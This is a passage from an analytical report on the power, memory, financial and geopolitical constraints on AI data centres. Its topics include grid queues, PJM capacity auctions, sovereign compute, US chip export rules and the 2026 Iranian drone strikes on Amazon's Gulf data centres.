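The table compares typical waits. Most figures come from the IEA (2026), and the Northern Virginia figure comes from CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*.

| Requirement | Typical wait |
|---|---|
| The data centre itself | 18 months to 3 years |
| A new chip factory | About 2 years |
| Transformers | 2–3 years |
| Gas turbines | About 5 years |
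| Grid connection, Northern Virginia | Up to 7 years |
| Grid connection, many other places | Up to 5–10 years |

Despite these waits, the United States has spare electricity capacity for most of the year, because utilities build for the few hours when demand peaks. *Works in Progress* magazine argues that there is no energy shortage and that the difficulty is connecting so many new customers. But most customers expect power in the peak hours too, and the grid consultant Rob Gramlich told Fortune (2026) that utilities do not generally connect customers they cannot serve reliably. A shortage therefore tends to cause queues before it causes blackouts. Some data centres can shorten the wait by accepting a provisional connection, which lets the utility interrupt their supply when the grid is strained.

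The queues also exaggerate demand. In Texas, requests from large customers, most of them data centres, grew from 63 GW in December 2024 to more than 230 GW in January 2026, although the state has never used more than 85 GW at once. Sofi (2026) explains in *The Political Constraint on America's Data-Center Power Buildout* that developers may ask several utilities about the same project before choosing a site. Engineers still have to study each request, so speculative projects delay serious ones. Many grid operators now demand larger deposits and proof that a project is ready.

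### Gas plants on site

Many developers in the United States hope to avoid the queue for grid connections by generating their own electricity from gas. The IEA counts 47 GW of these projects, but its satellite tracking found that builders had started clearing land or building at only about a fifth of them. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter summary of the agency's work, puts all proposed on-site capacity at 70 GW, with 5.6 GW under construction.

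A site that relies on its own gas plants needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than its load, according to the IEA. When a power plant breaks down, a large grid can draw on hundreds of others, but an isolated site needs its own spares. For example, a 1 GW campus with 100 MW turbines needs ten to carry the load, plus three more if the operator wants to cover one in maintenance and two breakdowns at once, which is 30% extra capacity. With 250 MW turbines, it needs four to carry the load, plus two more to cover one in maintenance and one breakdown, which is 50% extra.

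The load also changes too fast for the turbines. The IEA describes a block of AI training servers whose demand rose from 6 MW to 30 MW in a quarter of a second, according to New Power's *Data centres need batteries, UPS and capacitors to stop load swings*. Neither gas turbines nor diesel generators can respond that quickly, so the developer has to add batteries or capacitors.

Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, and a developer who orders a third more than the site needs, to have spares, makes the shortage worse for everyone else. The IEA doubts that on-site generation would get the whole industry power faster. It expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas generation to power data centres by 2030. If that range is total installed capacity, including spares, the turbines could supply roughly 9 to 21 GW of load.

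Nuclear power is further off. The IEA reports that data-centre operators have signed conditional agreements to buy the output of 45 GW of small modular reactors, up from 25 GW at the end of 2024. These agreements do not oblige anyone to build the reactors.

### Memory and money

Manufacturers of AI servers have been short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to an AI chip, since late 2025. The leading systems had less than 150 gigabytes in 2023 and should have more than 1,000 by 2027. Each gigabyte also takes three times as much silicon wafer as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. Between late 2024 and early 2026, memory prices rose about tenfold and stocks fell from almost four months' supply to around three weeks. The IEA expects the shortage to last until at least late 2027, because new factories take about two years to open.

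Even so, the industry can grow very fast. Analysts cited by the IEA think there is enough high-bandwidth memory for at most 25 GW of new AI servers a year through 2027. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the world's AI data centres had a total capacity of about 30 GW at the end of 2025, so adding 25 GW in a year would nearly double that.

CSIS regards chips as a secondary concern and argues that hyperscalers cannot get enough electricity to run the ones they already own. That may be true at particular sites, but it is hard to reconcile with the tenfold rise in memory prices if it is meant to describe the whole industry. Companies would have little reason to bid so high for server parts they could not power. Some may be buying early, though, because they expect the power to arrive before the next batch of chips.

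The war with Iran exposed another weak point in the chip supply, its dependence on helium from the Gulf. Chipmakers use helium for cooling and to keep their equipment free of contamination. Qatar produced about a third of the world's supply until strikes on its gas facilities stopped much of that production. Chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea, which had bought more than half of their helium from the Gulf, continued production in early 2026 by drawing on stocks and other suppliers.

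Money has not yet been the main limit, but the industry is running out of its own cash. The leading hyperscalers and the newer companies that rent out AI computing plan to invest $715 billion in 2026, more than the entire American energy sector invested in 2024. This will use almost all the cash their businesses generate. AI companies borrowed about $200 billion in 2025, and the IEA thinks data centres will need $3.9 trillion of investment from 2026 to 2030. Investors have become more cautious. By February 2026 the newer companies had lost almost all the stock-market value they had gained since the previous March. If lenders lost confidence, they could halt dozens of projects within weeks, a more sudden effect than the gradual delays caused by a shortage of transformers.

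### Why developers will pay so much for power

The IEA estimates that an AI data centre costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt including its computers, or $40–50 billion for a 1 GW site. OpenAI's plans imply a similar cost. In October 2025 it expected to spend more than $400 billion on nearly 7 GW, or about $57 billion per gigawatt.

Suppose a 1 GW site costs $45 billion, runs at full power all year and pays $80 per megawatt-hour for electricity, and its owner writes off the cost over five years:

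Electricity: 1,000 MW × 8,760 hours × $80 = $0.7 billion a year

Site: $45 billion ÷ 5 = $9 billion a year

Electricity is then about 7% of the combined cost. Five years is a reasonable life for chips but too short for a building, so a more careful calculation would give a somewhat lower cost for the site. Electricity prices vary considerably between places and contracts, but they would have to be very high to change the result.

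| Electricity price per MWh | Annual bill for 1 GW | Share of combined cost |
|---|---|---|
| $40 | $0.35 billion | 4% |
| $80 | $0.70 billion | 7% |
| $160 | $1.40 billion | 13% |
| $240 | $2.10 billion | 19% |

Waiting for electricity costs a developer far more than paying a high price for it. If the servers arrive before the power does, they lose $9 billion in value a year, or $750 million a month, while earning nothing. One month's loss would cover the cost of doubling the electricity price from $80 to $160 per megawatt-hour for a whole year. A sensible developer would delay ordering the chips, but would still lose customers to competitors.

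These figures explain why Elon Musk's xAI rented gas generators small enough to travel by road when it faced a long wait for grid power in Memphis. A developer could afford a nuclear plant, which costs a fifth to a tenth as much per kilowatt as the data centre it would supply, but the plant would not be ready soon enough.

However, paying more does not produce more transformers this year. In the short run, a rich buyer mostly moves ahead of other customers, who then wait longer or pay more. Industries that spend a much larger share of their budget on electricity than data centres do, such as aluminium smelting, cannot compete at those prices.

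### The "electron gap"

OpenAI's *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025) warned of an "electron gap" between the United States and China. A month later Lehane (2025), the company's chief global affairs officer, repeated the warning in a letter to the White House science office. China added 429 GW of generating capacity in 2024, while the United States added 51 GW. Lehane urged the government to aim for 100 GW of new capacity a year.

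China's spare generating capacity is another reason for concern. The energy analyst David Fishman told Fortune (2025) that the country's reserve margin, the generating capacity beyond peak demand, has never fallen below 80–100%, whereas American regional grids typically keep about 15%. Chinese planners can therefore treat data centres as a way to use up surplus electricity. American utilities have little recent experience of expanding because, as Anthropic points out, demand rose by less than 1% a year for two decades. In 2025 Anthropic expected American AI to need at least 50 GW by 2028, but one transmission line in the Midwest took 13 years to complete.

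*Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (Anson Ho and colleagues, Epoch AI, December 2025) argues that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. A separate Epoch AI study of a hypothetical national AI project concluded that the government could supply the electricity without much difficulty, and that chips would remain the tighter limit for a while.

The cost figures support Epoch AI's view, since companies that spend so little of their budget on electricity can afford expensive ways of getting it. OpenAI's record also supports it. In April 2026 its Stargate project had 0.3 GW running in Abilene, Texas, and six other American sites under construction. By late 2026 the Abilene site alone had 0.824 GW for computing.

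OpenAI also had an interest in the answer, since its letter asked for tax credits, federal loans, quicker permits and a strategic reserve of copper and other materials. That does not make its figures wrong, but 100 GW a year is four times the AI server capacity that the world's memory makers can support. Lehane's target also covers ordinary growth and the replacement of old power plants, so it is a target for the whole economy and not just for AI.

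Epoch AI's argument therefore seems stronger for the period up to the end of 2027. OpenAI's warning is more plausible for the years after that, when new memory factories will have opened and the largest sites may be far bigger. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that the leading machine in 2030 will need 9 GW if past growth continues, about seven times the computing power of the largest site in late 2026. In a region with a seven-year queue, a developer who applied for a grid connection today would not have it by 2030.

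### Can plentiful electricity make up for scarce chips?

China could run much less efficient chips than the United States without running short of power. If American AI data centres have three-quarters of the world's 30 GW of AI capacity, they can draw about 22 GW. On Epoch AI's estimates, Huawei's hardware at Horinger needs about 2.5 times as much electricity for the same computing as the American site Colossus 2. To match the American total with Huawei's chips, China would need:

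22 GW × 2.5 = 55 GW, or about 480 TWh a year at full use

China's electricity consumption grew by roughly that amount in 2025 alone. At $80 per megawatt-hour, that much electricity would cost about $38 billion a year, some $23 billion more than electricity for the American sites. This estimate is rough because it applies one site's efficiency to a whole country, but it would have to be off by a factor of several before electricity became the obstacle.

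China's main obstacle is the number of chips. Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and American export controls prevent China from buying the difference. Cheap electricity lets Chinese companies run old chips for longer and use inefficient ones that an American company would reject, but they still have too few chips.

CSIS's *The Rise of “Watt’s Law”* argues that national advantage increasingly depends on who converts electricity into AI output most efficiently. That is a sensible priority for a country short of power, but one short of chips should care more about how much computing each chip can do, and might reasonably accept a high electricity bill to get it. The 2.5-fold efficiency gap with American chips may also be temporary. AI hardware improves by about 40% a year in computing per watt, so the gap amounts to less than three years' progress,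 though American chips will be improving as well.

China might gain more from pooling its chips than from its surplus power. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* describes a scenario in which China puts 10% of the world's computing into a single national project while the leading American company has 15–20%. The United States would still be ahead, but by much less than it is in total national computing.

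China's electricity surplus would matter a great deal if Chinese companies could get more chips, either because Huawei increased production or because Washington relaxed its controls, since they could power the chips without a long wait. But even with this surplus, developers have cancelled many data centres, and senior Chinese officials, including the president, have warned against overinvestment in them.

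### Who pays in PJM

The political argument over data centres is sharpest in the region served by PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid and wholesale power markets for more than 67 million people in 13 eastern states and Washington, DC. Developers there plan 48.5 GW of data centres, equal to about 30% of the region's peak demand in summer 2025.

PJM holds auctions in which it pays power plants, up to three years ahead, to be available when demand is highest. In December 2025 it bought capacity for the year beginning June 2027. The price reached the maximum that federal regulators allowed, according to PJM (2025), and the total follows from the quantity:

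134,479 MW × $333.44 per MW per day × 366 days = $16.4 billion

Monitoring Analytics (2026), the market's independent monitor, recalculated the auction with data centres removed from the demand forecast, and the total cost fell by $6.5 billion. Commentators describe the effect as either 40% or 65% because $6.5 billion is 40% of the actual cost and 65% of what the cost would have been without data centres.

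About $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion came from data centres that did not exist yet. The estimate also largely assumes that the supply of power plants would have been the same without them. If owners had built plants faster, the same data centres would have raised the price less. The auction's price limits push the estimate down, because the cap held down the actual price and the minimum stopped the recalculated price from falling as far as it might have. The monitor thinks the auction would have cost $26.3 billion without PJM's temporary limits. PJM has not adopted the monitor's figures, and not every customer pays the auction price. Data centres clearly raised the cost, but the exact amount depends on assumptions that no one can test.

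The next auction, in July 2026, also cost $16.4 billion. The monitor attributed $6.3 billion of that to data centres, and $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion total for the last four auctions, according to Utility Dive. For the third auction in a row, PJM failed to buy as much capacity as it wanted (Carrier Management, 2026). In December 2025 it had fallen 6,517 MW short, which it blamed on the surge in data centres and the difficulty of getting equipment.

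High prices are not attracting new power plants in PJM as they should, according to Julia Hoos of the consultancy Aurora Energy, who warned of "an intervention doom loop" in *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows* (Howland, 2026). Timing is part of the problem, because an auction pays for capacity at most three years ahead and a gas turbine takes about five years to arrive. For now, much of the extra money goes to owners of existing plants.

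The burden also falls unevenly, so a capacity price can anger voters without deterring developers. The $16.4 billion comes to about $245 per person in the region, though businesses pay much of it. A 1 GW data centre buying capacity at the same price would pay roughly $120 million a year, little more than 1% of the combined cost of its electricity and equipment.

Where a grid has spare power plants and lines, a new data centre can lower other customers' bills by sharing the fixed costs. The IEA compares data centres to regular airline passengers, whose steady custom spreads the cost of planes over more tickets. PJM currently has too little spare capacity for data centres to lower bills in this way.

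### Paying for demand that may never arrive

PJM has tried to make data centres pay for the shortage. After the July auction it planned a one-off purchase of about 6,800 MW, but the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees wholesale power markets, did not accept every part of the plan. PJM (2026) filed a revised version on 29 October that would charge the cost to the large customers responsible for it.

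By then the shortage had begun to look much smaller. Utilities had lowered their forecasts for large customers, and analysts at the bank Jefferies thought that PJM might need to buy as little as 630 MW (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). A fall of up to 91% within months supports the complaint that households are paying for data centres that may never open. For that reason, consumer advocates from five states asked FERC on 27 November to postpone the next auction, which was due to open on 9 December (Liu, 2026, *PJM capacity auction opens December 9*).

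Better forecasts would help. FERC has warned that duplicate requests can lead utilities to count the same project twice, and PJM now screens for them. Its staff have also suggested that large customers post financial security for the capacity they plan to buy, according to Utility Dive. This would give developers a reason to withdraw requests they do not intend to pursue, though it would also favour the richest companies.

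In March 2026 the technology companies signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, agreeing to build, bring or buy the power they need and to pay the full cost of the infrastructure that serves them. Sofi doubts that anyone can enforce all of it, because federal regulators and grid operators control the wholesale markets, the states largely control household rates, and no institution has authority over both. The pledge also does not clearly cover the higher auction price that every customer pays when PJM includes a company's future demand in its forecast.

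In mid-2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, stopped new hyperscale data centres for a year, the first statewide moratorium of its kind. Like consumer advocates, she argued that New Yorkers should not pay for power lines and equipment built for customers who might never fully materialise. Local opposition had already blocked or delayed 20 American projects worth $98 billion in the second quarter of 2025.

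The Atlantic Council's *Backlash against data centers could cost the US its AI edge* (2026) argues that politicians and technology companies must win public support if the United States is to keep its lead in AI. A refusal by a single state, such as New York, does the country little harm because developers can build elsewhere. At least 37 states offered tax incentives for data centres in late 2025, and New York is not one of the main clusters. A moratorium in Northern Virginia would do far more damage, because cloud companies build there to be close to their existing data centres and could not easily build the next one in another state.

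## Can a country rely on data centres that are abroad or foreign-owned?

A country that cannot build enough data centres itself can rent computing abroad or let foreign companies build on its territory. Either choice gives outsiders some power to interrupt its supply of computing. The term "sovereign compute" can obscure this, because a country may control a data centre in some respects but not in others.

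### Four kinds of control

| Control over | Who has it | What they can do | How soon it would hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territory | The host government | Inspect, seize or close the site | Hours or days |
| Ownership and operation | The company that runs the site | End a customer's service | Minutes to weeks |
| The operator's legal duties | The government of the operator's home country | Demand data or forbid a service | Days to months |
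| Chips and software | Suppliers and their governments | Refuse new chips, parts or updates | Months to years |

The times are approximate, but they matter for planning because a country has to prepare for a sudden loss of service in advance, while it can prepare for a slow loss of supplies after it begins.

The French AI company Mistral runs one of the European Union's largest AI data centres at its campus in Paris, as McNeil reports in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026). The site operates under European law. But virtually every AI chip and rack in European data centres comes from a few suppliers outside the EU, according to Ceccarelli's *AI Chips and Systems for EU Compute Infrastructure* (2026), a European Commission presentation. France has far more say over this site than over an American-run one, but an American chip embargo would stop Mistral from expanding it.

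An American-run site in Paris would have nearly the opposite problem. Its owner could get new chips easily but would have to obey American law. Under the CLOUD Act, US law enforcement can require American companies to hand over data they control, wherever they store it. Malikussaid and Sutiyo (2025) point out in *The Impact of the Russia-Ukraine Conflict on the Cloud Computing Risk Landscape* that complying could break European privacy law, which allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover.

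### Who runs the data centres outside the United States?

Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, tried to measure how often foreign companies operate a country's data centres. In 2024 they asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute projects". They searched by hand where it found nothing clear, and they reviewed every entry. They listed 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, with $360 billion of reported investment.

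| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese, including sites in China | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic, outside China | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

The last row is the biggest weakness. Among projects with a known operator, American companies run those that account for about 75% of the investment. Their share of the whole sample could be between 48% and 84%, depending on who runs the remaining projects.

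Investment is also an imperfect measure of computing capacity. Land and labour cost more in some countries, large buyers get discounts, and a dollar spent on chips in 2024 bought much more computing than one spent in 2020. Planned projects count as much as finished ones. Many projects have no published value, which could distort the comparison between operators. The American-run projects appear to be about four times as valuable as the others on average, but that may be partly because American companies publish their spending more often.

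The researchers combine their result with an estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States:

54% + (46% × 48%) = 76%

Richardson and colleagues conclude that the US government could claim legal authority over roughly three-quarters of the world's capacity. This figure combines a 54% share of capacity with a 48% share of investment, some of it not yet spent, so it is best read as a sign that American authority extends well beyond American territory. They also stress that a legal claim is not the same as control, which depends on whether the company cooperates and what the host government does.

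American influence over the chips is even wider. American companies designed the chips in every AI project whose processors the researchers could identify.

### Losing a supplier

Microsoft showed in 2025 that an operator can cut off part of a state's military without an order from any government. In August The Guardian reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store phone calls intercepted through mass surveillance of Palestinians. Microsoft's terms of service prohibit that use. Its president, Brad Smith, told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had checked its own business records, without opening the customer's files, and found evidence supporting parts of the story. Microsoft then disabled some of the Israeli defence ministry's storage and AI services, but continued its cybersecurity work for the country.

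The unit had kept the calls in a Dutch data centre. According to a Guardian report excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, it appears to have moved them out of the Netherlands within days of the article, before Microsoft acted. The report also cites intelligence sources who said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. If so, the unit kept its data when it lost Microsoft as a supplier, because it had a warning and an alternative. Russian companies had fewer alternatives in 2022, when Amazon, Microsoft and Google suspended or sharply reduced their business in Russia.

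A government that buys from a domestic company would still face this risk, as the Pentagon learned from its dispute with Anthropic over contract terms. But its own courts and laws would give it more ways to respond.

Ukraine's experience is the best argument for relying on data centres abroad. After Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, the government changed its rules to let ministries store state data in foreign clouds. Records such as the land register could then survive a missile strike on servers in Kyiv. Diia, the app that Ukrainians use for identity documents and public services, kept running and added wartime services. Malikussaid and Sutiyo call the cloud companies' help invaluable but do not identify records that Ukraine would otherwise have lost, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

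Russia, by contrast, tightened its rules on keeping citizens' personal data inside the country, which also makes censorship and surveillance easier. The two governments faced different threats. Ukraine's data was in physical danger at home and had friendly hosts abroad, while foreign suppliers had just left Russia. A country that could face both bombardment and the loss of foreign services would want copies at home and abroad, preferably with more than one company.

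Copying data is much easier than replacing computing capacity. A state can copy its land register onto a small number of disks, but if it rents 50,000 AI chips, it cannot keep them when the contract ends.

### The UAE's bargain with Washington

The United Arab Emirates accepted American conditions in return for Nvidia's processors and other advanced technology. It agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in the American data centres of Stargate, the venture that builds sites for OpenAI, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The Emirati partner is G42, an AI company controlled by the country's national security adviser, who is the president's brother. The first phase in the UAE is a 1 GW cluster costing $30 billion. Officials are reportedly spreading later phases across the country because of the Iranian attacks.

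In July 2026 the US Commerce Department let the Emirati government and approved companies, including G42, buy advanced chips without individual licences. The department cited the Emirates' help against Iran and investments in the United States (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). G42 must become an American company within nine months, and critics fear that it could still rent capacity to China (Mattone, 2026, *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* ["Trump Unblocks Chips for the Emirates Despite the Chinese Risk"]).

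If G42 does become American, the United States will control the operator, its legal duties and its chips, and the UAE will control only the territory. That still gives the UAE some leverage, because it could close or seize the site. But it has also given up Huawei, its main alternative chip supplier, which weakens its position if the United States changes the terms. This may be a small loss for now, since Huawei makes far fewer AI chips than Nvidia.

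The financial price is harder to judge. The Emirati ambassador said in October that a $1.4 trillion plan to invest in the United States was ahead of its first-year targets, but did not disclose the targets or an itemised total, according to EconoTimes (2026).

### Europe's gigafactories

The EU wants more capacity on its own territory and under its own rules. On 30 July 2026 it invited bids for up to seven "AI gigafactories". Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) gives the minimum sizes as 75,000 AI chips at four sites and 100,000 at the other three:

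(4 × 75,000) + (3 × 100,000) = 600,000 chips

At 1.5 kW per chip, they would need about 900 MW for computing. At their minimum size, all seven together would be slightly smaller than the single Amazon campus that serves Anthropic. According to McNeil, they would still more than double the capacity of the EU's existing network of 19 public AI data centres.

The public bodies backing the EU's AI gigafactories will promise to buy computing time instead of paying for construction. This gives private investors some guaranteed income. The EU's share is capped at 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment, and the participating countries must at least match it, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026). The EU has committed €1 billion so far. Another €4 billion depends on its next long-term budget, and matching national money would bring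 the public total to €10 billion. The organisers hope for a further €20 billion from private investors. EuroHPC JU expects to choose the winners in early 2027 and to see them operating within 18 months, according to its announcement *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026).

Open Future, a European think tank, objects that the tender allows American hyperscalers to be major customers, and that the services they sell from the sites may be exempt from the sovereignty conditions. The Commission's reasonable answer is that a site without enough customers will fail, and so won't protect anyone's independence. In a report to the European Parliament, the Commission warns that relying on American cloud companies puts the continuity of critical services at risk. A European operator with American customers is better placed than an American operator to keep those services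 running, provided its contracts give European public services priority in a shortage.

The gigafactories will do little to reduce the EU's reliance on American chips. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, which are all American companies, according to european.cloud (2026).

### The American rule on rented chips

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's best chips could legally rent them in another country. American officials had held since 2009 that providing computing over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

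The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed much of this gap on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, Macau or any country under an American arms embargo. BIS says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around the existing chip controls through third countries (BIS, 2026).

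The threshold is low. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives it as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second:

12,000,000 ÷ (1,979 × 8) = about 760 H100s

Five racks of Blackwell chips would exceed that limit. Operators cannot avoid it by dividing a customer's work among linked sites, because the rule counts those sites together.

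BIS cannot easily switch off chips that are already in Malaysia, so the rule relies on the threat of restricting future supply. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". An operator that wants more chips has a strong reason to comply. Enforcement will be harder where Chinese customers use other companies to conceal their identity, because the requirement depends on what the exporter knows.

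The rule also restricts chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts many sales to companies with American headquarters. Those countries can therefore get chips more easily by inviting in an American hyperscaler than by building their own company. If they invite one in, the American government will gain influence over the operators as well as the chips.

### National or pooled capacity?

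Clancy and Naugle propose measuring a country's AI sovereignty as the share of its total computing that comes from sovereign sources. They compare dependence on foreign capacity to flying from another country's airfield, which that country can close. The risk is real, but the measure ignores how much computing a country has, so a country with only one small computer of its own would get a perfect score. It would also have given Ukraine a lower score for moving its records abroad to keep them safe.

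Building enough data centres at home to meet all of a country's needs is expensive, and projects often run late. The Commission estimates that each gigafactory will cost at least €4–5 billion. Requirements to keep data inside a country can raise companies' data-management costs by up to 55%, according to research cited by Malikussaid and Sutiyo. Richardson and colleagues found reports of delays, cancellations or other serious setbacks at 12% of the projects in their sample, and at about a quarter of those in France, Ireland and the Netherlands.

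Allies can share these costs and spread their sites over several countries, so that one attack or blackout does not stop them all. Eighteen EU members have joined the gigafactory purchase, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform. But the allies may all need the same chips at the same time, and the host government will then be under pressure to serve its own citizens first. Agreeing on priorities beforehand would help, though a treaty protects a country less than having the chips in its physical possession.

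A government could keep its most important services running with a data centre smaller than a gigafactory. At the IEA's estimate of $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, a 10 MW AI data centre would cost $400–500 million. If all its power went to computing, it could answer 240 million simple text queries a day at 1 watt-hour each, or complete 2.4 million tasks at 100 watt-hours each. The government would also need a model it could run without the developer's permission, such as one with downloadable weights.

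Such a reserve would be far too small to train a leading model, and pooling makes most sense for training. A country can survive a delay of a few months in training much more easily than a week without its hospital records or tax system.

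## What happened when data centres were attacked in 2026, and was it lawful?

Many customers of Amazon's data centres in the Gulf lost computing services in March 2026 after Iranian drones hit the buildings. Researchers believe this was the first deliberate military attack on commercial data centres. Six months later, Amazon admitted that it could not recover some customers' data. The strikes also raised the question of when an army may lawfully bomb a building that holds both military and civilian servers, which had been mostly theoretical until then.

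### The strikes from March to July

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February, and Iran responded by firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. On 1 March Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), reported that "objects" had struck one of its data centres in the UAE, "creating sparks and fire". Firefighters shut off the power and the generators, according to 404 Media. AWS logged this strike at about 4:30 p.m. UAE time (4:30 a.m. Pacific), although several accounts put the first strike before dawn.

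The next day, AWS said that drones had directly struck two of its facilities in the UAE and that a strike close to a third, in Bahrain, had damaged it (w.media, *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war*, 2026). Outsiders cannot tell whether the drone in Bahrain was aimed at the data centre or at something else.

American and Israeli forces reportedly bombed at least two data centres in Tehran on 5 March, according to *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026). An analysis from Georgia Tech cites a newspaper report that a missile, apparently American or Israeli, hit a data centre of the state-run Bank Sepah on 11 March. In August, *Egypt Independent* mentioned only one American attack on an Iranian data centre, so the number of strikes is uncertain.

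Also on 11 March, the Iranian news agency Tasnim published a list of "enemy technology infrastructure" in the region. The list covered 29 facilities in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar and the UAE, according to a CSIS count cited by Small Wars Journal (2026). On 31 March Iran threatened American technology companies by name. The next day a fire broke out at a company site in Bahrain. The interior ministry blamed an Iranian attack but did not name the company. A source told the Financial Times that the site was Amazon's, as reported by Pattanaik (2026) in *Amazon's Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*.

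On 2 April, Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have struck Amazon in Bahrain and an Oracle data centre in Dubai, according to bne IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* (2026). The Amazon claim is credible because a second AWS availability zone in Bahrain failed that month, but the only evidence for the Oracle claim is the Guards' own statement.

The fighting resumed in the summer after an interim ceasefire collapsed. In July the Guards claimed to have "attacked and destroyed" the core of Amazon's Bahrain data centre with missiles. w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026) notes that AWS's public status page had no confirmation of this. If the claim is true, the missiles hit a cloud region that had been offline since April.

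| Date in 2026 | Site | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 March | Two AWS facilities, UAE | AWS statement | Confirmed |
| 1–2 March | AWS facility, Bahrain | AWS statement | Damage confirmed, intention unclear |
| 5 March | At least two data centres, Tehran | Secondary reports | Reported |
| 11 March | Bank Sepah data centre, Tehran | Newspaper report | Reported, attacker uncertain |
| 1 April | AWS facility, Bahrain | Anonymous source, official report of a fire, later AWS update | Probable |
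| 2 April | Oracle data centre, Dubai | Revolutionary Guards | Claimed |
| July | AWS facility, Bahrain | Revolutionary Guards, press report | Claimed, no AWS confirmation |

It is still unknown whether the strikes interrupted any military work. Iranian media said the data centres supported "the enemy's military and intelligence activities", and AWS declined to comment on that claim, according to Kahn. The Pentagon probably kept little data there because of its storage rules. The legal scholars Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt write in Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* that cloud contractors must store Pentagon data in the United States or on Pentagon premises unless an official approves an exception. They think it more plausible that an armed force used the sites to run AI models, since a nearby data centre responds faster, but they know of no evidence that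 any did.

### Why the cloud failed

Each AWS region has at least three availability zones, all within 100 km of one another (Chan 2026, *Iran's revenge*). If one zone fails, the others take over its work. By 2 March, two of the three zones in the UAE were badly impaired.

The arrangement works well against accidents because a fire in one zone does not make a fire in another more likely. Suppose each zone has a 1% chance of a serious failure in any year. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least two of the three fail in the same year is:

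(3 × 0.01² × 0.99) + 0.01³ = 0.03%, or about once in 3,400 years

An enemy with more than one drone can cause several failures on the same day, which makes that calculation irrelevant. The zones are also close together relative to the range of the weapons.

Losing two of three zones overloads the third. Suppose each zone can handle 100 units of work and normally handles 60. If one fails, the other two can share the 180 units and run at 90 each. If two fail, all 180 units fall on a zone that can handle only 100. Many cloud databases also keep a copy in each zone and accept a change only when most of the copies have recorded it, which is impossible when only one of three copies is working. AWS reported that the third zone in the UAE was operating normally in early March, but that some services there were disrupted because they depended on the other two. At least 25 services were down and 34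 were degraded.

AWS had guards, fences, cameras and alarms to keep intruders out of the sites, but these did not help against the attacks. Data centres also have contingency plans for natural disasters, but their owners did not design them with a military attack in mind, according to *Clouds of war* (2026), from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute.

### What customers lost

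People in the UAE had trouble using banking, payment, ride-hailing and food-delivery apps. Small Wars Journal puts the disruption at more than 24 hours, though the data centres were still not working properly on 11 March. The damage stayed local, which Chan contrasts with earlier AWS software faults that had disrupted services around the world. An accident can do as much harm to the websites hosted at a single data centre. A fire at a French data centre in 2021 took 3.6 million web pages offline, according to Moffet and Travers in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*.

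Most customers followed AWS's advice to move to other regions, but some of the others lost data permanently. On 15 September AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones (Markovic, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, 2026). In Bahrain the company had "exhausted every option" for data that customers had not moved in time (Geo News, *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres*, 2026).

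Repairs have been slow. In September AWS was still trying to restore the other two UAE zones, including the one that had been working in early March, and was replacing damaged infrastructure. It promised news on the UAE "in the coming months" and on Bahrain in early 2027. AWS has not disclosed how many customers permanently lost data.

Customers who kept a copy of their data in another region recovered much better than those who had spread their copies across several buildings in the same city or country. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* therefore treats the strikes as a challenge to the idea that a state is safest when it keeps all its data at home. But RUSI also asks whether a government should rely on American cloud companies for resilience if an enemy is attacking their buildings because they are American.

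### Dispersing and burying a 5 GW campus

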